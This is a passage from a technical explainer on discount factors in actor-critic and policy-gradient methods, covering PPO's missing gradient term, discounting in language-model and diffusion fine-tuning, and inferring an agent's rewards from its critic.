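Any γ above 0.01 would fix this example, because the value at the second choice would then include enough of the 100 that follows. But Nota and Thomas point out that similar cases exist at 0.99 or higher when the task is long. Suppose the second choice comes 100 steps after the first, and the final reward 500 steps after that. At γ = 0.99, the final 100 is worth only 0.66 at the second choice, so a₁ is worth −1.34 there and a₂ is worth +1.34. This outweighs the difference at the first choice, and the program again learns a₂. Yet always choosing a₁ has a discounted return of 0.51 from the start of the episode, against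 −0.51 for a₂, and the undiscounted totals are still 99 and −99.

The example is less artificial than its single parameter makes it look. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many states, and an agent that can't tell two states apart has to treat them alike, as in the two rooms with identical buttons.

### What eight well-known papers claimed

Nota and Thomas checked how researchers describe this update. To avoid choosing papers by hand, they took the papers for all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular collection of programs: A3C (with its variant A2C), ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All eight algorithms leave out explicit outer discounting in the actor's update, and only one of the papers mentions the omission.

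Two of the papers contain false statements about the gradient. The A3C paper, which had 2,859 citations by February 2020, presents the update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the discounted return. The ACKTR paper makes a similar error in its definition of the policy gradient. Nota and Thomas find the claims in three other papers misleading, though not all for the same reason.

The SAC paper acknowledges that programs usually don't discount the distribution of states. It says that such methods "optimize average reward, with the discount serving to reduce variance", and cites Thomas's 2014 paper. Nota and Thomas reply that this overstates the 2014 result, which holds for tasks without episodes and only under a special condition. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) describes the condition as a distribution of states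 that doesn't depend on the policy. Under that condition, the agent can't influence how often it visits each state, so it has little reason to plan ahead.

The revised version of October 2026 specifies that the proof concerns the expected update over whole episodes, with exact action values and data from the current policy. SAC and some of the other algorithms reuse old data or add further terms, so the proof doesn't apply directly to their complete updates. It also doesn't rule out a gradient within a single PPO batch, because PPO's formula is an ordinary function of θ while the batch and its advantage estimates stay fixed. But each new batch brings a new function, and the proof shows that the successive update directions need not all be gradients of a single objective. Nota and Thomas did not count the PPO paper's claims as misleading, because those claims refer only to a finite batch.

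### The part of the gradient that is missing

In *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022), Nota compares the update with the undiscounted goal instead. For any γ, the expected total reward equals

J(θ) = Σₛ d_γ(s)V_γ(s)

where d_γ(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1−γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. In effect, the sum puts back what V_γ leaves out, by adding a small share of the discounted value of every later state. The policy affects both factors, so the gradient has two parts:

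∇J = Σₛ d_γ(s)∇V_γ(s) + Σₛ V_γ(s)∇d_γ(s)

The first part is F, the update without the outer factor. The second part, which the program leaves out, is the policy's effect on how often the agent visits each state. In the example with one parameter and γ = 0, the first part is −2p(1−p). Choosing a₁ more often also takes the agent more often to the state with reward 100 and less often to the one with reward −100, which adds 200p(1−p). The sum, 198p(1−p), is the true gradient of the total reward. The greedy agents in the average-reward section ignored the same effect.

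Tang and colleagues reached a similar decomposition and call the usual update a partial gradient of the undiscounted total. Nota adds that the missing part is at most a constant times (1−γ). If γ rises towards 1 quickly enough while the learning steps shrink, training therefore settles where the gradient of the total reward is zero. Learning steps of 1/i and a discount factor of 1 − 1/i at update i would satisfy his conditions. As in ordinary gradient methods, the resulting policy may not be the best one, even if no small change improves it. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that keep γ_C at 0.99.

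Tang and colleagues also looked for ways to work towards a high discount factor γ′ from estimates made with a lower γ. Their Taylor expansion starts with V_γ and adds corrections:

V_γ′(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + (γ′−γ)E[ V_γ(s₁) + γV_γ(s₂) + γ²V_γ(s₃) + … ] + …

The first correction treats the discounted values of later states as extra rewards, and each further correction does the same with the previous correction. With a reward of 1 at every step, γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999, the estimate starts at 100, rises to 190, then 271, and eventually approaches 1,000. Stopping early leaves a bias but avoids some of the noise in the later corrections.

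The same expansion can set the weights of the actor's updates. The weight at step t ranges from the theorem's γᵗ, with no corrections, to γ′ᵗ, with all of them. When γ′ is close to 1, γ′ᵗ is close to the usual weight of 1, so leaving out the outer factor is close to one end of this range.

Tang and colleagues tested both ideas with PPO on simulated robots, with five runs per curve, and scored the undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps. Mixing in the estimate with one correction generally improved on ordinary PPO, though the tuned weight on that estimate was only 1 per cent. Weights based on 100 corrections also tended to do better than the equal weights of ordinary PPO. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the score excludes rewards after step 1,000, so actions shortly before then should get less weight.

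### Why a discounted critic helps

If the score is a plain sum of rewards, γ_A = 1 is correct and a γ_C below 1 is the error. Zhang and colleagues examined why a γ_C below 1 nevertheless works better. They trained PPO on robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with at most 1,000 steps per episode. Each curve averages 30 runs, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each curve. They left out GAE because its parameter λ would have made the effect of the discount harder to isolate.

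The first experiment compared γ_C = 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best value was always below 1, and setting γ_C to 1 usually reduced the score. The obvious explanation is variance, because ordinary PPO trains its critic on the summed rewards of almost the whole remaining episode. Three further experiments tested whether variance is the full explanation.

The first version of PPO trained its critic by temporal-difference learning, which makes the training targets less noisy. With the critic's discount factor γ_C set to 1, this version beat ordinary PPO in four tasks, so variance does matter. But it still worked better with γ_C below 1.

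In the second, they reset the simulator to each visited state, tried extra actions there, and averaged the results into the critic's target. With an accurate critic, the extra samples should only help. The results roughly matched this expectation at γ_C = 0.99, but at γ_C = 1 the extra samples significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. These samples lead to states the critic hasn't been trained on, so the drop suggests that an undiscounted critic generalises less well to new states.

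The third experiment removed the discount and used a fixed horizon H, so the critic predicted the plain sum of the next H rewards. To do this, it learned every horizon from 1 to H, with a separate output for each on top of shared layers. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the longest horizon tested, 1,024, covered a full episode, but a shorter one usually worked best. In a second version, the network always learned all 1,024 horizons, and the actor used the output for H. With this change, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best choices.

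A shorter H gives the actor the same short-sighted estimates in both versions, but it helped only when the network also no longer had to learn the longer horizons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that γ_C affects bias and variance, and also how easily the network learns useful features. A small calculation without sampling noise supports this conclusion. For random features on a chain of 100 states, the best possible fit to the true values became worse on average as γ rose, though they don't claim that this always happens.

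The designer in all these experiments wants to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards, so a γ_C of 0.99 is a device of the algorithm, like the shorter planning horizons in the previous section.

### When the designer does want early reward

Zhang and colleagues then treated the discount factor as a preference of the agent and scored policies by their discounted return. Under this score, the theorem requires the outer factor, with γ_A = γ_C = γ. They compared the corrected program, DisPPO, with ordinary PPO on 12 combinations of a robot and a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in eight of them, even by the discounted score.

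They attribute DisPPO's weaker results to how little it learns from late steps. To test this, they built a third program, AuxPPO, in which two policies share network layers. One acts in the environment and trains with weights γᵗ, as the theorem requires. The other trains with the remaining weights, 1−γᵗ, and never acts, so late steps can improve the shared features without directly changing how the robot acts. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all eight cases where ordinary PPO had won, and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five of them.

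They also created tasks where late steps are misleading. The reward changes sign once γᵗ falls below 0.05, which at γ = 0.99 happens after about 300 steps. A robot that earned reward for running forwards then loses reward for it. The steps after the change barely affect the discounted score, but ordinary PPO gives them full weight. In 10 of the 12 cases, PPO fell far behind both DisPPO and AuxPPO.

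A designer who cares mostly about early reward may therefore still do better with γ_A = 1, provided that what the program learns from late steps also helps in early ones. In the unaltered tasks, a robot probably needs much the same skill to run well at step 800 as at step 20. Setting γ_A = 1 is then a device, even though γ expresses a preference. When early and late steps require different skills, the mismatch is no longer harmless, and a designer who has written down only γ = 0.99 may not notice that the program is training heavily on steps that barely affect the score.

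### Separate parameters and shared ones

Wang, Zhou and colleagues defend the usual update in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025). In a 2026 revision, they prove that it reaches the best possible discounted return when the policy is a table with separate parameters for every state. The theorem holds for any constant learning rate, but assumes exact updates without sampling noise and a nonzero chance of starting in every state. It also assumes that episodes are certain to end or, in a continuing task, that the agent can get from any state to any other.

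This is compatible with Nota and Thomas's result. When the policy is stored as a table, the outer factor changes how quickly the program learns in each state, but not which actions it makes more likely there, because both versions use the same Q_γ. As long as every state keeps getting some weight, the program can learn the best action in each one. These choices don't conflict, because some policy is best in all states.

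When states share a parameter, a change that helps in one state may hurt in another, and the weights determine which state the update favours. In the worst-case example, the first choice pushes the parameter towards a₁ with a strength of 2, and the second pushes it towards a₂ with a strength of 4. At γ = 0, the theorem gives the second choice no weight, while the usual program gives both full weight. If the two choices had separate parameters, the agent would learn a₁ first and a₂ second. It would get the best discounted return, +1, but its undiscounted total would be 1 + 2 − 100 = −97. A guarantee about the discounted return is therefore of little use to a designer who cares about the undiscounted total.

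Leaving out the outer factor can speed up learning in the tabular setting. Wang and colleagues show that, with or without the factor, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1 over the number of updates. Let d_γ*(s) be the share of discounted visits that go to state s under the best policy, and d*(s) the share of undiscounted visits. If every state has a single best action and the learning rate is the same in both cases, the ratio of the error without the factor to the error with it approaches the average of d_γ*(s)/d*(s) over all states.

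Consider a task with two states and γ = 0.5. If 80 per cent of episodes start in the first state and half of those continue to the second, the ratio is about 0.97, so the usual program does slightly better. If half the episodes start in each state and the first state always leads to the second, the ratio is 1.05 and the corrected program does better. This comparison rescales each program's weights to add up to 1 and then uses the same learning rate for both, so it leaves out the reduction in total weight that discounting causes.

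Wang and colleagues prove a weaker result for neural networks. After the same rescaling, the usual update differs from the correct discounted one by at most a constant times (1−γ). Under further conditions on the policy and the score, training keeps returning to points where the correct gradient is small, and the bound on its squared length shrinks like (1−γ)². At these points, small changes to θ hardly improve the score, but the policy may still be poor.

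The longer the task, the closer γ must be to 1. For episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, their upper bound on the total difference between the two sets of state frequencies is about 2,000(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the bound is 20, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 2. The bound becomes informative only when γ is above 0.999, where the effective horizon is longer than the episode.

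Nota and Thomas's experiments with neural networks are more reassuring than the limits, but much smaller than most uses of PPO. They compared the two updates on two four-by-four grids and on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing up to a target height, with ten runs of each. As γ rose, the updates and the resulting scores generally became more alike. At lower γ, the usual update sometimes learned faster, though on one grid the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings. In another small example, where one parameter controls the policy on the whole grid, the usual update reached the same best score as the corrected one, and reached it faster. Shared parameters allow the worst case without making it typical, and Nota and Thomas acknowledge that nobody has fully explained why the usual update works so well in practice.

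### What "the agent maximizes discounted reward" can mean

For a program with γ_C = 0.99 and γ_A = 1, the statement is accurate about single actions. Training makes an action more likely when its consequences, discounted from the moment it is taken, are better than average for that state. Training treats an action at step 500 the same way as one at step 0. Under Wang and colleagues' conditions, this is enough to make the whole of a policy stored as a table optimal for the discounted score.

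With a neural network, the statement can be false about the policy as a whole. Because states share parameters, improving the policy in some states can worsen it in others, and the usual update doesn't weight those states as the discounted score does. Someone who knows the rewards and γ_C can't work out the resulting policy without also knowing which states the agent visits and which of them share parameters.

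It isn't safe to call the objective undiscounted either. In a forum post, *The role of the discount factor gamma in policy gradient algorithms*, a user of the RLlib library noticed that its code has no outer factor. The user concluded that the program maximises the plain sum of rewards even when γ is below 1, and that γ only trades bias against variance. This fairly describes what most designers intend, and it agrees with the GAE paper. But the worst-case agent ends with a total reward of −99 when 99 was available. Its updates are exact, so more data would not help.

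The 0.99 in a list of PPO settings therefore describes how much later rewards counted in the critic's evaluation of each action. It is evidence about which behaviour training encouraged, but it does not show the rate at which the trained agent would trade later reward for earlier reward. To find that rate, one would have to offer the agent choices between earlier and later rewards and observe what it does.

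## Discounting in the training of language models

Developers also use PPO and related algorithms to train language models, where the standard setting is γ = 1 instead of the 0.99 common in robot tasks. Returns stay finite without a discount because every answer ends. A discount would also change the training objective, since a longer correct answer would receive less reward than a shorter one.

### One decision per token

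A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat each token as one step of a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the environment involves no chance. The episode ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer.

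Only the complete answer receives a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In mathematics, a program called a verifier can score the result instead, often giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLHF programs usually also subtract a small penalty, β·log(π/π_ref), at every token to keep the model close to the version it started from. Here π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the current and original models.

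*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares this process with Atari games. A game can return to an earlier screen, but a text only grows, so the possible texts form a tree. An agent can't circle forever to avoid a penalty the way the discounted robot did in the planning example.

Shen and colleagues set γ to 1 because episodes always end and a token's position shouldn't affect how much the reward counts. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) adds that often only the finished answer shows whether the model was right, so discounting would weaken the signal that training depends on. The paper by He and colleagues also uses γ = 1.

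### Shorter estimates without a discount

Without a discount, training has to adjust thousands of token choices using one noisy score. Programs can reduce the noise with λ, the second parameter of GAE, instead of γ. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use neither to reduce noise when they train models on mathematics problems with PPO. They set both λ and γ to 1, so the advantage of every token is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point.

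*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO-based RLHF uses a λ of about 0.95, while training with verifiers uses values very close to 1. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a prediction error 500 tokens ahead has a weight of less than one in a hundred billion, so the estimate for an early token depends almost entirely on the critic. As long as the critic is accurate, a low λ creates no preference for short answers.

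GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is used as the advantage for every token in that answer, and the calculation doesn't use γ.

Wen and colleagues set λ to 0 on problems where the critic has proved accurate. Their program has the model continue part of an earlier answer for up to 10,000 tokens, then uses the critic's estimate at that point instead of waiting for the final score of a full answer, which can have 50,000 tokens. On other problems, the model finishes the answer and the program uses the real score, which corresponds to λ = 1.

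They trained a model with four billion parameters on olympiad proofs. It passed GRPO's best average score of 18.5 per cent using 2.5 times less computation to generate text, and later reached 20.6 per cent. The model stopped improving earlier when they cut the 10,000 tokens to 2,000, or when they relied on the critic for every problem. As in Jiang and colleagues' planning experiments, the useful horizon depended on how accurate the estimates were, while the objective was always the undiscounted final score.

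### A second γ inside the advantage estimate

A training recipe can use γ = 1 in its return and a different γ in GAE. Shen and colleagues report that several RLHF programs set the GAE γ slightly below 1 to control variance on long answers, while leaving the final reward undiscounted. Whether this is harmless depends on where the program applies the second γ.

If γ appears only in the weights on the critic's prediction errors, it acts like a slightly lower λ. But in the standard formula, which Shen and colleagues also give, γ appears in the errors as well, so the critic learns discounted values. For an answer of T tokens with a final reward R, no penalties along the way and λ = 1, the errors add up to

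Âₜ = γᵀ⁻ᵗR − V(sₜ)

The training program adds the full reward R at the last token of an answer, but the discounted return at the first token is only γᵀ⁻¹R, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. At γ = 0.999, the factor γᵀ⁻¹ is 0.61 for an answer of 500 tokens and 0.14 for one of 2,000. If the model is equally likely to be right whether it finishes soon or continues for longer, the update makes finishing soon more likely. The training log records the total reward without discounting, so it doesn't show this pressure toward shorter answers.

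Leaving out the outer factor γᵗ⁻¹ from the policy-gradient theorem also changes how much the discount affects each token. If the only reward, R, comes at the last of T tokens, the full theorem multiplies γᵗ⁻¹ by γᵀ⁻ᵗ, so R has the same weight, γᵀ⁻¹, at every token. The usual update omits γᵗ⁻¹, so the weight rises from γᵀ⁻¹ at the first token to 1 at the last. In a 2,000-token proof with γ = 0.999, the weight at the first token is about 0.14.

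### How a discount favours short answers

If γ is part of the return, the goal is to answer briefly as well as correctly. The table shows the discounted value of a correct answer whose reward is 1.

| γ | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | Value of the short answer relative to the long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.000000002 | 3.5 million times |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 4.5 times |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.16 times |
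| 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal |

Suppose a model can solve a kind of problem by a careful method that takes 2,000 tokens and is right 95 per cent of the time, or by a quick method that takes 500. At γ = 0.999, the quick method earns more discounted reward if it is right more than about 21 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.99999, it has to be right more than about 93.6 per cent of the time. The first setting would make most users worse off, while the second might suit someone who pays for each token.

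A designer who added γ = 0.999 only to reduce noise would accidentally change the goal. More data would then make the model better at finding short answers, including ones that are often wrong.

A result by He and colleagues shows how much simpler the problem is without this preference. For each possible next token, they calculate the probability of reaching a correct answer if every later token is picked at random. In a tree with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, always taking the token with the highest such probability is optimal. If a correct answer can still be reached, at least one token has a probability above zero, so the rule never enters a branch that contains only wrong answers.

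The proof uses γ = 1, and the result can fail with a discount. Suppose that after token A, one more token completes the answer, and a random choice of that token is correct half the time. Token B always leads to a correct answer, but that answer is ten tokens long, including B. At γ = 0.95, random continuation is worth about 0.48 after A and 0.63 after B, so the rule chooses B. The best plan, A followed by the correct second token, is worth 0.95. Without a discount, that plan and choosing B are both worth 1.

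Some researchers discount to get shorter answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer, and relies on Blackwell optimality to choose the shortest of the most successful policies. The discount has to be very weak to keep success ahead of brevity in this ranking. The reward for a correct answer after T tokens is multiplied by γᵀ, which is roughly 1 − (1−γ)T for γ close to 1, so each token reduces the reward by about 1−γ. At γ = 0.99999, a thousand extra tokens lower the reward by about 1 per cent, and a method that needs them is still worth using if it raises the success rate by more than that proportion.

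Unlike a fixed penalty per token, a discount gives the model no reason to cut short a hopeless attempt if a wrong answer earns 0, because a reward of 0 stays 0 at any length. If wrong answers have negative rewards, discounting gives the model a reason to prolong them. Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, −0.5 for a wrong answer in that format and −1 for an answer outside it. With their setting of γ = 1, delay doesn't help. At γ = 0.999, an answer that earns −1 would count as −0.61 after 500 tokens and −0.14 after 2,000, so a model that couldn't solve a problem would be penalized less for a longer response.

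Setting γ to 1 doesn't make training neutral about length either. If the RLHF penalty averages 0.0001 per token, an answer of 500 tokens loses 0.05 and one of 2,000 tokens loses 0.2. GRPO's original formula also averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 2,000-token answer has a quarter of the weight of one in a 500-token answer. This weakens both the push towards long correct answers and the push away from long wrong ones, so Li and colleagues' description of it as a penalty on very long answers fits only the correct ones. To find out why a model's answers have become shorter or longer, one has to check all of these settings as well as γ.

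### The case against raising γ during training

Li and colleagues examine a theoretical difficulty with γ = 1. TRPO, the algorithm from which PPO developed, guarantees that an update won't lower the return if the new policy stays close enough to the old one. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. In their version of the guarantee, the distance may not exceed

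(1−γ)/(8γ)

in any state. This limit is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99, 0.000125 at 0.999 and 0 at 1. Without a discount, the only update that meets the condition is no update at all.

One could try to avoid this by starting with a lower γ and raising it towards 1, as François-Lavet and colleagues did with Atari games. Li and colleagues argue that this won't work for language models. The reward usually comes only at the end and is often all or nothing. A γ below 1 shrinks it exponentially with the length of the answer. As γ rises, the size of the rewards keeps changing, which makes them harder to estimate.

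The figures in the table support the argument. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens is worth practically nothing, so training at that setting could teach only short answers. At γ = 0.9999, the same answer would be worth 0.82, and the model would have to learn methods that the lower setting did not reward. By contrast, points arrive every few seconds in many Atari games, so even a short horizon contains some reward.

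Li and colleagues don't test the argument with an experiment, and part of it depends on the algorithm. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the change in scale if all correct answers had the same length, but when lengths differ, it wouldn't cancel the advantage of short answers over long ones. Their solution is to keep γ at 1 and tune the permitted distance. This gives up the guarantee, which covers the worst case and is little help in choosing an update size that works well in practice.

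### One discount for the task and another for credit

A designer may want an agent to value speed and still need a separate discount for training. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) built a task with both in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* The agent has to identify a hidden target and can answer at any time. It can also call tools, which return uncertain evidence at a cost. A correct answer earns δ^C, where C is the total cost of the calls, and a wrong one earns nothing.

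Here δ is an objective discount factor applied per unit of cost instead of per step. Wu and colleagues vary δ, the costs and the reliability of the tools between episodes, and include all three in the prompt. The same trained network therefore has to adjust its patience from one episode to the next.

The second discount, the credit discount γ, matters when the agent is also rewarded for progress along the way. A hand-written verifier scores each call by how much it improves the agent's best answer or certainty, minus its cost. γ sets how much credit the current call gets for later progress.

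An example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose there are two targets, the first is right with probability 0.8, and each of two tools points to the right target 75 per cent of the time. Each call multiplies the final reward by 0.98. Answering at once gives an expected reward of 0.8. If the first tool points to the second target, the first target is still more likely, at 57 per cent, so one call never changes the answer. But if both tools point to the second target, its probability rises to 69 per cent.

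The best plan is to call one tool, answer if it confirms the first target, and otherwise call the other. This plan is worth 0.84. It is better than answering at once for any δ above about 0.944, if each call has a cost of 1. Yet the first call on its own lowers the expected reward by 0.016, and only the possible second call raises it, by 0.056 on average. If progress means the change in expected reward, the credit for the first call is

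−0.016 + 0.056γ

This is positive only when γ is above about 0.29. An agent trained with a lower γ would answer at once, although calling is the better choice under the designer's δ of 0.98.

Wu and colleagues looked for the point where this conflict disappears in their task. They chose verifier settings for which γ = 0 favours the same actions as a one-step rule, which judges a call as if the agent had to answer right afterwards, and γ = 1 favours the same actions as a full planner, which maximises the final reward. They then compared the two rules in situations where the best actions differ clearly.

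Between γ = 0.50 and 0.70, the training objective went from mostly favouring wrong actions to mostly favouring right ones. Over the same range, the trained agents went from agreeing more often with the one-step rule to agreeing more often with the full planner. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the last conflicts between the two objectives disappeared. Raising γ further had almost no effect on the agents' choices or their final reward.

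These thresholds are specific to this task and to the situations Wu and colleagues selected, so 0.95 isn't a safe value in general. A task in which the benefit of a call appears only ten calls later would need a higher γ. Blackwell's threshold also depends on the task.

They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on descriptions of the tools in ordinary language. The model behaved like the full planner when rewarded only for the final outcome, and more like the one-step rule when given the one-step progress reward. The difference remained when they reworded the descriptions. This test didn't vary γ between 0 and 1, and the model received the tools' reliability as numbers and chose from a fixed list of actions. The test supports the claim that the training reward shapes how far ahead a language model looks, but it doesn't establish a threshold for agents that browse the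 web or write software.

### Denoising steps in image models

Tokens take time to produce, and a user may care about the wait, but the steps in an image generator have less to do with anyone's preferences. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a fixed number of steps. Reinforcement learning can treat each step as an action and reward the finished image.

Earlier work on fine-tuning diffusion models also usually set γ to 1. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, multiply the reward by γᵗ⁻¹ when t steps are left. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, for example, the reward would have full weight at the last step and a weight of 0.006 at the first. Their reasons are that early steps have less influence on the final image and that the model's prediction of that image is least reliable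 while there is still a lot of noise.

Every image takes the same number of steps, so the discount can't favour shorter sequences. If the final reward were the only term, discounting would multiply it by the same constant for every image, and the best policy wouldn't change.

But Kang and colleagues also penalise departures from the original model at each step. The discount makes the reward weaker relative to this penalty in the early steps, so training changes those steps less. The best policy under their training objective therefore depends on γ, even with unlimited data. They judge the results by the quality and variety of the finished images, and a viewer has no reason to care which steps departed from the original model. The discount is still a device of the algorithm, although it changes the training objective.

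### The time preferences a model states

Researchers can also ask a trained language model whether it would rather have a reward now or later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between money now and other sums later. They found that a hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o better than an exponential one.

These answers don't reveal the γ used in training. The training discount applies per token, while the questions are about calendar time, and the model needs about as many tokens to choose the early payment as the late one. A discount per token therefore gives it no reason to prefer either. If a model did apply γ = 0.999 per token to money, its choices would be absurd. At 50 tokens a second, a payment would lose half its value every 14 seconds, so the model would choose a dollar today over any realistic sum next month.

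A model can thus state impatient preferences after training with γ = 1, or patient ones after training with a discount. The hyperbolic pattern could also come from the human-written text that models learn from, since people often discount hyperbolically, or from uncertainty about whether a promised payment will arrive, which Sozou showed can produce the same curve. Choices between sums of money don't distinguish these explanations.

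The answers may also depend on whom the model infers they are for. Wu and colleagues' agents had to take their discount from the prompt, and a language model could do something similar with less explicit cues. It might recommend the early payment to a student with rent due on Friday and the later one to a pension fund, even though its weights and training γ are the same in both cases.

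## Reading goals from a trained value function

A researcher who has an agent's network might look for the agent's goals in its critic, because the critic assigns every state a value that training derives from reward. A state can have a high value because the agent receives a reward there or because the state leads to a reward later, and the researcher has to know the discount factor γ to distinguish the two.

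### One value function, many rewards

Suppose V is the optimal value function for a reward R and a discount factor γ. Each action then has the value

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γV(s′) ]

and V(s) is the largest of these values in state s. Now take any other discount factor γ′ from 0 up to but not including 1, and define a new reward:

R′ = R + (γ−γ′)V(s′)

With the new reward and the new discount factor, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes

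E[ R′ + γ′V(s′) ] = E[ R + (γ−γ′)V(s′) + γ′V(s′) ] = E[ R + γV(s′) ] = Q(s, a)

Every action has the same value as before, so V also satisfies the Bellman equation for R′ and γ′. Because γ′ is below 1, only one function can satisfy that equation. V is therefore the optimal value function for both pairs, and the best actions are the same. This is the same fact as Pitis's theorem that each γ has exactly one reward matching the agent's true utilities.

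The same substitution works for a critic that estimates the value of the current policy instead of the best policy, with the current policy's value function in place of V.

A researcher who has the critic but not the reward can calculate rewards from the critic's values by assuming a discount factor γ′. If the agent always takes the same action in state s, and that action always leads to state s′, its reward must be V(s) − γ′V(s′). Each choice of γ′ gives a different list of rewards, and all of them fit the critic perfectly.

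### A key, a door and a coin

Suppose an agent can either take a coin, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task, or pick up a key, which gives no reward. With the key, it can open a door one step later, which gives a reward of 1 and also ends the task. At γ = 0.9, picking up the key has a value of 0.9, so the agent prefers it to the coin. A researcher who assumes a different discount factor, γ′, will conclude that picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 − γ′.

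| Assumed γ′ | Apparent reward for the key | Apparent reward for the door | Value of taking the key, door working | Value of taking the key, door jammed | Predicted choice, door jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Key |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Key |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Coin |
| 0.9 (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Coin |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.09 | Coin |

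As long as the door works, we cannot tell the rows apart by observing the agent. If the door jams, so that trying it ends the task with nothing, the coin is the better choice under the true goal. But any reading with γ′ below 0.4 still assigns the key a reward of more than 0.5, which implies that the agent will take the key. Assuming too low a discount factor makes the key look like an end in itself when it is only a means.

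Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred rewards, even when the assumed factor looks reasonable. If an agent with γ = 0.99 is 50 steps from its only reward, which is 1, its state has a value of about 0.61. A researcher who assumes γ = 0.9 will attribute only about 0.005 of that 0.61 to the final reward, and the remaining 99 per cent or more to rewards for the steps along the way.

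Assuming too high a discount factor makes means look like costs. At γ′ = 0.99, the agent seems to dislike the key slightly and take it only for the sake of the door. Jamming the door doesn't expose this error, because the reading still correctly predicts that the agent will choose the coin. Moving the door so that its reward comes seven steps after the agent takes the key does expose it. The key's true value falls to 0.48, which makes the coin the better choice, but the reading with γ′ = 0.99 puts the key's value at 0.84 and wrongly predicts that the agent will choose the key.

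These tests need an agent that can respond to the change. A network that has stopped learning and has never encountered a jammed door may keep taking the key because its values are out of date. To find out what its goal favours, the researcher has to let it keep learning from its original reward. The reading with γ′ = 0 may well be better, though, for predicting what the frozen network does next.

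Potential shaping also changes the rewards without changing the best policy, but it keeps γ the same and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this preserves the best policies in every environment. If Φ is the agent's value function, the shaped rewards are 0 for the key, 0 for the door and −0.4 for the coin. If the door jams, trying it gives −1, so the key is worth −0.9 and the coin is better by 0.5, as it is under the true rewards. R′ has no such guarantee because it contains values from the old environment, and nothing subtracts them when the door jams.

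### Two discount factors or two environments

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, usually without access to a critic. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what can be learned from behaviour alone. Their agent receives a bonus, weighted by τ, for varying its choices, and takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The frequencies of its choices therefore show how much better one action is than another.

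Their first theorem takes any such policy, any γ and any function v of the states. Exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with v as its value function:

R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

With ten states and five actions, there are 50 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 40 independent numbers because the five probabilities in each state add up to 1. The ten missing numbers are the values of the states, which a critic would provide. The researcher would still need γ, and one known reward can be enough to find it. For example, if picking up the key gives zero reward, then 0.9 − γ′ must be 0, so γ′ is 0.9.

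Their second theorem shows that two agents with the same reward can reveal it, up to an added constant, if they have different discount factors or act in different environments. Suppose one agent in the key example has γ = 0.9, another has γ = 0.25, and τ is 0.1 for both. The first takes the key about 98 per cent of the time and the second about 8 per cent. These frequencies imply that the key is worth 0.4 more than the coin to the first agent and 0.25 less to the second. If k is the key's reward minus the coin's and d is the reward for the door, then

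k + 0.9d = 0.4

k + 0.25d = −0.25

The solution is d = 1 and k = −0.5, the true rewards. Agents that valued the key for its own sake would have taken it equally often at both discount factors.

The theorem has demanding conditions. Both agents must be optimal, and the researcher must know their complete policies, both discount factors, τ and the transition probabilities. The two problems must also be "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

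w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃E[w̃(s′)]

holds for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. Here γ̃ and the second average belong to the second agent. Each side is a change in reward that leaves one agent's behaviour as it was, so the condition rules out changes that neither agent's behaviour would reveal, apart from adding a constant.

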